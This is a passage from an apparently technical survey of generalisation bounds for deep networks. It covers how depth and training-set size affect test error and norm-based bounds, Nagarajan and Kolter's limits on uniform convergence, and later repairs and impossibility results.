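Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the rank of the hidden layers' outputs, for which the evidence is stronger than for the rank of the weights. They also give each network its own measure of complexity, so the worst network in a class does not determine the bound for the others.

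They begin with a probability distribution π over networks, fixed before the data are seen. For a trained network f, let B(f, ε) be the set of networks whose losses are within a distance ε of those of f. The pointwise dimension of f is

log( 1 / π(B(f, ε)) ).

The pointwise dimension of a network f is small if many networks behave almost like f. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is at most of order ε + √(pointwise dimension / n), plus a small term, and we can choose the best ε for each network. This bound is close to a PAC-Bayes bound but applies to f itself instead of a randomised predictor.

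To estimate the dimension, Li and Xu compare two networks by replacing the weight matrices of one with those of the other, one at a time. Let F be the matrix of outputs that layer j − 1 of the trained network produces on the training data, with one column per example. Changing W_j to W_j′ changes the input to the next ReLU by (W_j′ − W_j)F. Later layers multiply this change by at most their sensitivity M. If the columns of F span only r directions, changes to W_j in all other directions do not affect the network's outputs on the training data.

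We then need about w_j · r numbers to describe how W_j acts on those r directions. We also need about w_{j−1} · r numbers to specify the directions, because π cannot depend on the data. The total for the layer is about (w_j + w_{j−1}) · r. Li and Xu prove that the information needed to identify the directions stays comparable to that needed to describe the weights, even when some directions matter much more than others.

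In practice, F has many small singular values instead of exact zeros, so they replace r with an effective dimension. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of LM²FFᵀ, and let R limit the overall size of the weights. The effective dimension is

½ Σ_k log( 8R²λ_k / (nε²) ),

where the sum includes only eigenvalues with R²λ_k ≥ nε²/2. Directions below this threshold change the output too little to matter at accuracy ε. Multiplying the effective dimension by w_j + w_{j−1} and adding up the layers gives what Li and Xu call the Riemannian dimension, apart from small terms.

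The sensitivity M can be as large as the product of the later layers' spectral norms, but it appears inside a logarithm. If we replace each logarithm by its argument, which is always larger, we recover a bound with the usual product of norms. The logarithm helps most when the eigenvalues fall quickly. If they fall slowly, a larger M also puts more of them above the threshold. Since the logarithm of a product of L norms can grow like L, the second factor of L in the low-rank bound may reappear. The example network's weights do not determine this bound, because a ReLU can raise the rank of a layer's outputs and the first layer's term depends on the inputs.

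### The condition that remains unproved

Li and Xu prove their bound without any assumption about how the features on new data compare with those on the training data. But this version contains the average of the features over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute. To replace it with a bound that uses only the training data, they need a further condition, which has two parts:

- In the directions that the training features use, the features on new data may be larger by at most a constant factor.
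- In all other directions, the features on new data must stay close to or below the threshold.

The condition must hold for every layer, every accuracy ε and every network within the weight limit, including the one that training selects. A large sample would usually make both parts of the condition plausible for one network fixed in advance, but a trained network could compress its features on the training examples and still spread them out on new inputs. Li and Xu leave open whether the condition follows from simpler assumptions about the features. They suggest splitting the sample as another approach, although we could also use the held-out examples to estimate the test error directly.

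### A complexity measure that falls with depth

Li and Xu trained residual networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, computed the Riemannian dimension from the training data, and found a result that the other bounds in this section do not predict.

| Network | Parameters | Gap in error rate | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.5% | 8.8 million |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 7.0% | 10.0 million |
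| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 6.3% | 6.3 million |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 6.4% | 5.2 million |
| ResNet-74 | 1.14 million | 6.2% | 3.2 million |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 5.8% | 2.6 million |

From 20 to 110 layers, the generalisation gap and the Riemannian dimension both fall, while Li and Xu's estimate of the VC-dimension rises about 40-fold. The Riemannian dimension does not track the gap exactly, since it rises at 32 layers before falling. The evidence is less convincing for width. In fully connected networks on MNIST, widening the variable layers from 64 to 4,096 units reduces the Riemannian dimension from 64 million to 48 million, but the gap varies between 1.6% and 2.2% without a clear trend.

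Even the smallest value in the table, 2.6 million, is too large for a useful guarantee. With 50,000 examples, √(2.6 million / 50,000) is about 7, or an error rate of 700%, before any constants. The theorems also cover only fully connected networks, so the Riemannian dimension measured for ResNets does not give a proven bound.

Li and Xu's method of estimating sensitivity may explain part of the fall. For the ResNets with 56 or more layers, they report that even the input images have an effective rank of zero. If the estimated sensitivities were correct, setting the first layer's weights to zero would change the scores by less than about ε on the training data. The network would then give every image the same scores, but the trained networks classify almost all training images correctly. So either ε is too large for an informative bound, or the sensitivity estimates are too small.

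Li and Xu estimate the sensitivity by the product of the later layers' spectral norms, and acknowledge that this gives a valid upper limit only under additional conditions. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals past the layers in that product. If the layers' norms are below 1, the product can shrink towards zero with depth even though the network remains sensitive to its input. Calculating the sensitivities directly would show how much of the fall remains.

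## What does added depth do to test error, and do the bounds predict it?

Most of the bounds so far rise with every added layer unless the weights or features also become simpler. In controlled experiments, test error falls with depth on some tasks and rises on others, and for some networks it falls and then rises. The quantities in the bounds often rank networks of different depths in the wrong order, and a measure that succeeds in one study can fail in another.

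### Failure to train

Test error is the training error plus the generalisation gap, so extra layers can raise it by making the data harder to fit or by widening the gap. The bounds concern only the gap, but the best-known problem with deep networks was that they were hard to train. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2016 that plain convolutional networks could have higher training error when they had more layers. In principle, a deeper network can always match a shallower one if its extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Residual networks, which He and colleagues introduced, made this easy. Their skip connections add each block's input to its output, so a block that outputs zero passes its input on unchanged. Networks with over a hundred layers then became trainable.

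More layers did not always help, even after the training problem was solved. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, point out that one of the original residual networks, with about 1,000 layers, generalised worse than shallower ones. To learn how depth affects the generalisation gap, we need to compare networks that fit their training data equally well.

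### Extra layers that add no new functions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, started with two fully connected ReLU layers and added layers to reach a total of three to nine. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and averaged the results over five random initialisations. Test accuracy rose consistently with depth, even when the added layers were linear, with no activations between them.

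What a network can compute does not explain the improvement from adding linear layers. Consecutive linear layers multiply to a single matrix, so if they are wide enough, the networks with three layers and with nine can represent the same functions. The Rademacher complexity of that class is therefore the same at every depth. A bound based on parameter count rises with each added matrix, even though test accuracy improves. The improvement must come from training, which selects different functions from the same class. Some of it could also reflect lower training error, because the comparison is between test accuracies rather than generalisation gaps.

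Wang and colleagues propose that each layer makes examples of the same class more alike. They measure the spread of the hidden vectors within classes relative to the spread between classes, and find that this ratio shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, so more layers produce more compression. They prove this for networks with only linear layers, assuming that the inputs are nearly orthogonal and that training has found balanced weights of minimum norm and approximately low rank. The theorem describes the training examples and does not bound test error.

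### When more depth hurts networks that fit

Nichani and colleagues trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a squared loss. With 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first stage, test loss fell up to a certain depth and then rose. These networks reached almost zero training loss, so the rise was not a failure to train. Networks with only 8 channels did not fully fit the training data, and their test loss fell and then levelled off. Nichani and colleagues suggest that well-known scaling studies found steady gains from depth because the networks in those studies did not fully fit their training data either.

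That cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and Xu's residual networks also classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly, yet their generalisation gap was smaller at 110 layers than at 20. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the loss function and the number of training images.

To explain the U-shaped curve, Nichani and colleagues study infinitely wide convolutional networks without activation functions, which behave like kernel methods. The kernel for two images x and x′ is xᵀΘx′, where each entry of the matrix Θ weights the product of one pixel of x and one pixel of x′. For one-dimensional images and filters three pixels wide, each extra layer replaces every entry of Θ with the sum of itself and its two neighbours on the same diagonal, counting entries beyond the edge as zero. If the network averages over all positions at the end, every entry of Θ starts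 at 1, so the initial kernel compares only the average brightness of the images.

For images of four pixels, ten layers raise the entries on the main diagonal to between 10,946 and 17,711. The entries that link neighbouring pixels are between 5,741 and 8,119, and the entry that links the first pixel to the last is still 1. Shorter diagonals grow more slowly because they lose more at the edges. Only the relative sizes of the entries affect the prediction. As depth increases further, the main diagonal dominates, and the kernel compares images pixel by pixel without relating neighbours. An intermediate depth combines nearby pixels at a useful scale.

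Nichani and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with ten training examples at a time. The test loss was lowest at about the depth where Θ was best aligned with the target. This is good evidence for the mechanism in linear kernels, but it is less clear that it operates in trained residual networks. In the linear model, the whole effect comes from the edges of the image. If the filters wrap around from one edge to the other, the proportions of Θ never change and depth has no effect.

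### The same networks on local and global labels

Changing only the labelling rule can reverse the effect of depth. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Is deeper better?*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on vectors of independent Gaussian numbers with either 2-local or 2-global labels. A 2-local label is the sign of the product of two fixed coordinates, such as x₁x₂. A 2-global label is the sign of a sum of such products over the whole vector, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_dx₁. They chose the learning rate by cross-validation and trained every network until it made no errors on the training data.

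With 10,000 examples and a width of 500, going from one to ten hidden layers lowered the test error for 2-local labels and raised it for 2-global ones. The same pattern held for products of three coordinates when going from one to seven hidden layers. When the label depended on a linear function of the input, one hidden layer did better than seven, and a linear classifier did best.

The number of parameters does not explain the advantage of depth on local labels. On the 2-local task with 500 inputs, a network with seven hidden layers of 100 units did better than one with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units, despite having about a tenth as many weights. The shallow networks were also expressive enough for the task, since one hidden layer of 10 to 100 units can represent these local labels almost perfectly.

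Mori and Ueda suggest that the difference arises because deep networks are more sensitive to small changes in the input. Changing one coordinate by about 1 is often enough to flip a local label, whereas flipping a global label typically takes a total change of order √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer, so a deep network can more easily give similar inputs different labels. To test this, Mori and Ueda trained networks on random labels, which favour neither kind of rule. When they altered one coordinate, the network with seven hidden layers changed its predictions more readily than the network with one hidden layer. This fits the explanation but does not prove that sensitivity causes the difference in test error.

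The effect of depth also depends on the learning rate. On 3-global labels, the deep network did better than the shallow one at small learning rates, but the shallow network did better when each used its best rate. The neural tangent kernel describes only training at small learning rates, so it wrongly predicts that the deep network does better at the best rates. The kernel also failed almost completely on the 2-local and 3-local labels, which networks of finite width learned. Guarantees that assume a network stays close to its kernel may therefore be a poor guide to how depth affects networks that learn features.

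### Architecture or gradient descent?

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tried to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training algorithm. They drew random weights repeatedly, kept only the networks that classified every training example correctly, and compared these with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. A random function fits n two-class labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 65,000 for 16 examples, so the method works only for tiny training sets. Theirs contained at most 32 images from two classes of MNIST or 24 from two classes of CIFAR-10.

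In all three architectures Peleg and Hein tried, the randomly sampled networks did worse on new images as depth increased, and the networks trained by gradient descent did about the same or worse. As width increased, gradient descent found better networks, but random sampling mostly did not. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent and the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

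For the randomly sampled networks, a PAC-Bayes bound would rise with depth, as the test error does. Let P be the distribution of the random weights, and let Q be the same distribution restricted to the networks that fit the data. If a random network fits with probability p, the divergence between Q and P is log(1/p). Peleg and Hein found that p falls with depth, so the divergence rises, and the bound rises with it. But this bound applies to networks drawn at random, not to those found by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein say that depth is not harmful in general, and that deeper networks can generalise well when there is enough data.

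### Ranking thousands of networks

These experiments each vary only a few settings. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 complexity measures for them, many taken from generalisation bounds. Their main comparison uses 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 convolutional layers.

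Training stopped when a network's cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, and the few networks that never reached it were discarded. If all networks had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

Jiang and colleagues score each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The score is the average over pairs. To isolate depth, they compute the score for a group of three networks that differ only in depth, then average over all such groups. A measure that ranks two of the three pairs in a group correctly scores ⅓ for that group. They do the same for the other six settings and average the seven results.

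In the table, the path norm uses squared weights. Sharpness is the inverse of the largest relative change in the weights that keeps the training error at 10% or less, whatever the direction of the change.

| Measure | Only depth varies | Average over the seven settings |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound, measured from zero | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | −0.91 | 0.12 |
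| The same product, L-th root times L | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Depth alone, with deeper networks ranked as less complex | 0.91 | 0.13 |

A score of −0.91 means a measure ranks about 95% of the pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks almost always had the smaller gap, while their parameter counts, spectral bounds and products of norms were larger. The spectral bound had a negative score for all seven settings, not only depth.

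The two Frobenius rows show how much the score for depth can depend on the form of the formula. Taking the L-th root and multiplying by L does not change the ranking of networks of equal depth, so the two versions have the same scores for the other six settings. The score for depth changes from −0.91 to 0.91, which accounts for the whole rise in the average from 0.12 to 0.38. The positive score also implies that the typical norm of a single layer fell as the networks became deeper. The product still grew because it had more factors.

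Just assuming that deeper networks have smaller gaps already scores 0.91 for depth, and the path norm scores only slightly higher. Over all pairs of networks, whatever their settings, the path norm scores 0.37, close to the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculate for a measure that captured depth perfectly and was random otherwise. The path norm does contain information beyond depth, since its scores for the other six settings are all positive in the main results. But it does not always fall with depth. In the ResNets that Gonon and colleagues measured, the version with squared weights was far larger at 152 layers than at 18.

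The evidence on margins is unclear, because Jiang and colleagues report a depth score of 0.76 for the inverse margin in their main results and −0.76 in their appendix.

### Every measure fails somewhere

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that an average score can hide consistent failures. A theory that predicts the effect of depth correctly in most settings but always gets it wrong in one is missing something about that setting. They therefore looked at each measure's worst case.

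They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of settings, using ten random seeds for each. The networks had two to six blocks of three convolutional layers, and the data came from CIFAR-10 or from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then compared combinations that differed in only one setting, such as two blocks against three. Each combination had ten networks, so each pair of combinations gave 100 comparisons, and they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap.

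They discounted differences small enough to be noise from the finite test set, which left 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width. In most pairs, extra width changed the gap too little to test the bounds' predictions.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures and found, for each one, at least one pair of settings in which it was wrong in every comparison. This was also true when they looked only at changes in depth, where many measures failed for most pairs of settings. A few measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds did better. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some based on Frobenius norms failed even though their formulas divide by √n. The product of these norms, for example, sometimes grew so fast with more data that the measure rose while the generalisation gap fell.

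The results for depth differed sharply between the datasets. On SVHN, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth. Any measure that falls with depth would have done the same, because the deeper network had the smaller generalisation gap in every comparison in Jiang and colleagues' SVHN experiments. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average, even though Jiang and colleagues had found a score of 0.93 for the path norm on the same dataset.

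Dziugaite and colleagues list several differences between the studies that could explain the disagreement. For example, most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, and the two studies covered different ranges of settings. The effect of depth may also have changed direction within the range they tested. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures did well on the step from three blocks to four but failed completely on the step from four to five. If the gap falls and then rises with depth, as Nichani and colleagues found for test loss, a measure that only rises or only falls must be wrong on one side of the turning point.

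### Why the bounds struggle with depth

An upper bound on test error can rise with depth while the error itself falls. If the bound goes from 500% to 800% while the test error falls from 8% to 6%, the theorem is true at both depths. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2015) overlooked this in *On the Depth of Deep Neural Networks*, where they proved a bound with a complexity term that can grow exponentially with depth and concluded that depth harms test performance. They also argued that deeper networks can fit the training data with larger margins, so test error should fall at first and then rise as depth increases.

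Nichani and colleagues' test loss curves are U-shaped, as Sun and colleagues predicted, but they do not confirm the reasoning behind that prediction. The networks Nichani and colleagues trained matched fixed target outputs almost exactly, so their margins on the training data were nearly the same at every depth. Larger margins therefore cannot explain why the test loss fell at first as depth increased.

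Bounds that ignore the data also fail to predict that depth affects the local and global tasks differently. In Mori and Ueda's experiment, going from one to ten hidden layers of width 500 increases the number of weights from about 0.25 million to 2.5 million for the local task and from about 0.05 million to 2.3 million for the global one. A parameter-counting bound rises in both cases, but the test error rises only for the global labels. As in the experiment with random labels, no formula that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples can distinguish two labelling rules on the same inputs.

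Bounds that contain measured norms can in principle distinguish between networks of different depths, but norms measured after training describe the effect of the extra layers rather than predict it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, where the norm of the trained weights gives a valid bound on the error, but multiplying the weights by ten afterwards changes the norm without changing any prediction. The norm results from how the algorithm and the data interact, and it is informative only as long as that interaction stays the same. Finding the norms of a deeper network requires training it, and its test error can then be estimated directly from held-out examples.

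Predicting the effect of depth in advance would require a theorem about how training changes the norms when we add a layer. If the layers otherwise stay alike, doubling the depth multiplies the spectral bounds by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, so the bounds would fall only if the product of the spectral norms divided by the margin fell by more than that factor. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, this ratio almost always rose with depth, even though the typical norm of a single layer fell.

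## Why can a bound grow while test error falls?

Norm-based bounds divide a term that grows with the network's norms by √n or a similar power of n, the number of training examples. In trained networks, the norms can grow so fast with n that the bound rises while the test error falls. Researchers disagree about whether the problem comes from the norms or from uniform convergence itself, the method behind nearly all of these bounds.

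### Norms that grow with the training set

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 and stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so all the networks fitted their training data about equally well.

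As the training set size n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but both spectral bounds from 2017 rose like n^0.68, even when the weights were measured from their initial values. At these rates, a training set 16 times larger reduces the test error to about 30% of its previous value and increases the bounds by a factor of 6.6. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4.

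A better reference point than the initial weights would not solve the problem. Two networks trained from the same initial weights on separate samples also ended further apart as n grew, so no fixed reference point can be close to both. A larger γ does not help much either. The median margin grew only like n^0.2, and with γ set to the median, the bounds still rose like n^0.48. This choice of γ also counts half the training examples as errors.

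The effect depends strongly on the batch size, the number of examples per step, and it is weaker in shallow networks.

| Network | Test error | Spectral bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.07) at best |

With batches of 32, the bounds do shrink, but on a logarithmic scale they shrink only about half as fast as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that larger batches make the updates less noisy, so the weights don't move as far. However, the bounds rank batch sizes in the wrong order. With 16,384 examples, larger batches lowered the bounds about a hundredfold but slightly raised the test error.

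The bounds probably behave better in shallow networks because the product of norms has fewer factors. If each of five spectral norms grows like n^0.2, their product grows like n, while the product of two such norms grows only like n^0.4.

Parameter-counting bounds also rely on uniform convergence, but they always fall like 1/√n, so uniform convergence alone cannot explain why the spectral bounds rise. Nagarajan and Kolter also argue that, in some settings, even the best choice of norms would not give a useful bound.

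### A good classifier that fails on a reversed training set

One example is a linear classifier that generalises almost perfectly. Each input has a signal part with a few coordinates and a noise part with D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32.

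The weights start at zero, and one gradient step sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal parts all point the same way and sum to 2nu, so they contribute 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the score of any input, which has the correct sign. The noise parts sum to a random vector that is nearly orthogonal to the noise in a new input but not to the noise in a training input, because the training input's noise is one of the terms in the sum.

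We now reverse the noise in every training input and leave the signal and the label unchanged. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, the table gives the score multiplied by the label, so a negative total is an error. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
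| Training example with reversed noise | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier misclassifies about 0.003% of new examples but every example in the reversed training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as likely a sample as the original. A uniform guarantee for typical samples must therefore also hold for the reversed set. The classifier's average loss on that set is 1, while its expected loss is close to 0.

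To show that no choice of class avoids this, Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest possible uniform convergence bound. They take a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ and restrict the class to the classifiers that the algorithm produces from these sets. The bound is the largest absolute difference between expected and average loss over all classifiers in the class and all training sets in the collection. It is algorithm-dependent because it leaves out every classifier the algorithm would not produce, and two-sided because it counts average losses above the expected loss as well as those below it.

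The theorem applies to δ of at most ¼ and any ε > 0. If D is at least of order both n·log(n/δ) and n·log(1/ε), the generalisation gap is at most ε, but the tightest bound is at least 1 − ε. Both statements hold for the zero-one loss and for the ramp loss with γ up to 1.

Excluding the reversed sets does not work. If we may exclude up to a quarter of all training sets, a random set is excluded with probability at most ¼, and so is its reversed copy, because it has the same distribution. So for at least half of all training sets, neither the set nor its reversed copy is excluded. For nearly all of these, the classifier trained on the set has a tiny expected loss but fails on the copy. Excluding different sets for each classifier could avoid the problem, but uniform convergence requires excluding the same sets for the whole class.

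The norm of the weights also grows with n in this example, as about 6√n. The inputs have norm about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the linear bound 2BC/(γ√n) is about 1.9 at any n. Most of the norm comes from memorised noise, which hardly affects new inputs. The theorem shows that the bound cannot fall here, but not that it must rise, as the spectral bounds did on MNIST.

Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with few parameters and a small bound. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks combine such a simple function with small fluctuations around the training examples, which make uniform convergence bounds loose but barely affect test error.

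### Two spheres, and a network that can hardly see length

To test a ReLU network, Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, again until 99% had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like 1/√n. They then built the counterpart of the reversed set by moving each training point along its radius to the other sphere and swapping its label. This set has the same distribution as the original, but the networks misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 points. Near each training point, the decision boundary bulges far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere in the training point's class.

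Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace this failure to positive homogeneity. Suppose that the only bias in the network is a constant b added to the output. Without b, the score would grow in proportion to the length of the input, so

f(1.1x) = 1.1·f(x) − 0.1·b.

A positive score assigns a point to the inner sphere. If a training point x on that sphere has score 10, the point 1.1x on the outer sphere has score 11 − 0.1b, where b is the bias. That score is positive whenever b is below 110, so a network with such a bias misclassifies the outer copy of every inner training point that it scores at 10.

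Bachmann and colleagues prove a version of this formula for infinitely wide networks trained with a squared loss. A large enough output bias or training set removes the effect. They conclude that the failure comes from an unusual dataset, where only an input's length determines its class, and a type of network that mainly uses the input's direction. This is a good reason not to generalise from the spheres to images, but it does not affect the theorem about the linear classifier, which easily detects the signal.

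### Repairing uniform convergence

In both constructions, the failure is in a direction that matters little in practice. Bartlett and Long (2021) point out in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation* that the classifier is accurate but performs badly on an unlucky sample. To guarantee good accuracy, we only need to rule out the opposite case, a bad classifier that performs well on its training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound. But they note that existing techniques bound the two-sided difference, and they prove that their argument also covers PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one-sided form. They also accept that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

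One way to keep uniform convergence is to apply it to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, introduce a surrogate Q, which resembles the trained predictor h but depends less on the training data. The gap of h is then, on average, the sum of three terms:

- the expected loss of h minus the expected loss of Q
- the generalisation gap of Q
- the training loss of Q minus the training loss of h.

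Uniform convergence has to control only the second term. In the linear example, Q could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. A separate calculation, like the one in the table, shows that h is nearly as accurate as Q on new inputs.

Negrea and colleagues also construct a surrogate by randomising part of the training data. In their example the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether most of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the mirror images of the training inputs, in which every bit is reversed. Uniform convergence fails because the classifier gets every example in this mirrored set wrong. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training input at random and averages over the results. Its errors are spread over so many possible inputs that it makes few even on the mirrored set. With 50,000 examples of 1,000 bits each, redrawing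 30 bits per example is enough to bound the original classifier's gap by about 0.2%.

Negrea and colleagues convincingly answer the claim that uniform convergence cannot contribute to an explanation of generalisation. However, they can design their surrogate because they know exactly what their classifier memorises, and they do not construct one for a trained deep network.

Another repair is to consider only interpolators, which are predictors that fit the training data exactly. The linear classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's example does not fit the reversed set, so that set no longer counts against it. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. With high probability, every weight vector of norm at most B that fits the n training labels exactly has an expected squared loss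 of at most

(1 + a small term) · B²T/n,

where T is the average squared norm of the inputs, and B is at least the norm of the true weight vector.

This formula is useful even though the norm grows with n. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the inputs vary about equally in many more than n directions. The smallest interpolator then has a norm of at most about ‖v*‖ + σ√(n/T), where v* is the true weight vector, because memorising more noise takes larger weights. Inserting this norm for B gives

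expected loss ≤ about (σ + ‖v*‖√(T/n))².

For σ = 1, ‖v*‖ = 1 and T = 100, the limit on the norm rises from 11 at n = 10,000 to 101 at n = 1,000,000, while the bound falls from 1.21 to 1.02. No predictor can have an expected loss below 1, the variance of the noise. At n = 1,000,000 the bound therefore exceeds the true expected loss by at most about 0.02, even though the limit on the norm has grown ninefold.

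A growing norm is therefore acceptable if it grows no faster than the formula allows. But the constant multiplying the bound must be close to 1, since a factor of 2 would leave the bound at twice the noise level however much data there is. Earlier results for general distributions had large constants and logarithmic factors. The proof by Koehler and colleagues assumes Gaussian inputs, and no comparable result covers the deep networks in which Nagarajan and Kolter saw the norms grow.

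### Limits on any method of proof

Other impossibility results do not depend on uniform convergence. Bartlett and Long study bounds on the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression with noisy labels. Excess risk is the predictor's expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. Their theorem covers every bound that uses only the learned predictor, the sample size n and δ, however it was derived. The bound must hold for all distributions of inputs and labels with suitably light tails, and it must not grow by more than a constant factor when n doubles. For most n, there are well-behaved distributions for which the excess risk is of order 1/√n but any such bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

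The proof compares a situation where every input is new with a second one where all training and test inputs come from a fixed list of 2n inputs, with new label noise on each draw. In the second situation, a sample with about n distinct inputs covers half of the list, and about 35% of the list appears in the sample exactly once. The interpolator reproduces the noise it has seen on those inputs, so its excess loss there equals the noise variance, and its overall excess risk is at least 35% of that variance. In the first situation, the excess risk goes to zero. But once we merge repeated inputs, the two kinds of sample look alike and lead to the same predictors, so a bound that is valid in the second situation is far too large in the first.

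Koehler and colleagues explain that their result does not contradict this theorem, because the theorem covers only bounds that cannot use the fact that the training loss is zero. Their bound uses that fact and the size of the inputs. It also assumes a Gaussian distribution, which excludes a fixed list.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, study classification bounds that may use the whole training set as well as the learned predictor. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true expected loss for every algorithm and distribution. If the class has VC-dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, every bound they study is off by at least about ⅛ for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, even when a function in the class labels all inputs correctly.

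A number like ⅛ comes from the case where the class shatters d equally likely inputs. At least half of them are missing from the training set. One algorithm may happen to label the missing inputs correctly and have an expected loss of 0, while another labels them by coin flips and has an expected loss of about ¼ or more. The training set and the predictor can look the same in both cases, so any estimate of the loss is wrong by at least about ⅛ in one of them.

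Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that use a full description of the algorithm. If the algorithm can learn a large enough part of a rich class, no such bound is tight for all distributions. Their main example is the class of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. For an algorithm that learns a suitable part of this class, every bound is off by at least ¼ on some distributions.

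| Result | Bounds it rules out | Bounds it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | two-sided uniform convergence for the learned predictor in their examples | one-sided bounds, bounds for interpolators only, surrogates |
| Bartlett and Long | bounds on excess risk from the predictor, n and δ alone, for the smallest interpolator in linear regression | bounds that also use properties of the inputs, such as their covariance |
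| Gastpar and colleagues, without the algorithm | bounds from the training set and predictor that are tight for all algorithms and distributions, if n ≤ d/2 | bounds that are tight only for some algorithms and distributions |
| Gastpar and colleagues, with the algorithm | bounds that are tight for all distributions, if the algorithm learns enough of a rich class | bounds that assume something about the distribution |

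Gastpar and colleagues argue that their first result covers bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms when they are applied to large networks, but accept that this is open to debate. Uniform tightness is also a demanding standard. These theorems do not rule out a bound that is accurate for networks trained by gradient descent on photographs but very loose for parity functions. They do imply that its accuracy would have to come from some property of photographs or of the training method, and most published norm bounds assume no such property.

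### The same test error with very different norms

Norms can also change for reasons largely unrelated to the data. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with 100 to 50,000 examples, changing only the optimiser or the learning rate. They measured the path norm with squared weights, divided by √n. Test error was similar across the three settings in the table. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

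| Training method | Path norm with few examples | Change as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls, then rises |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

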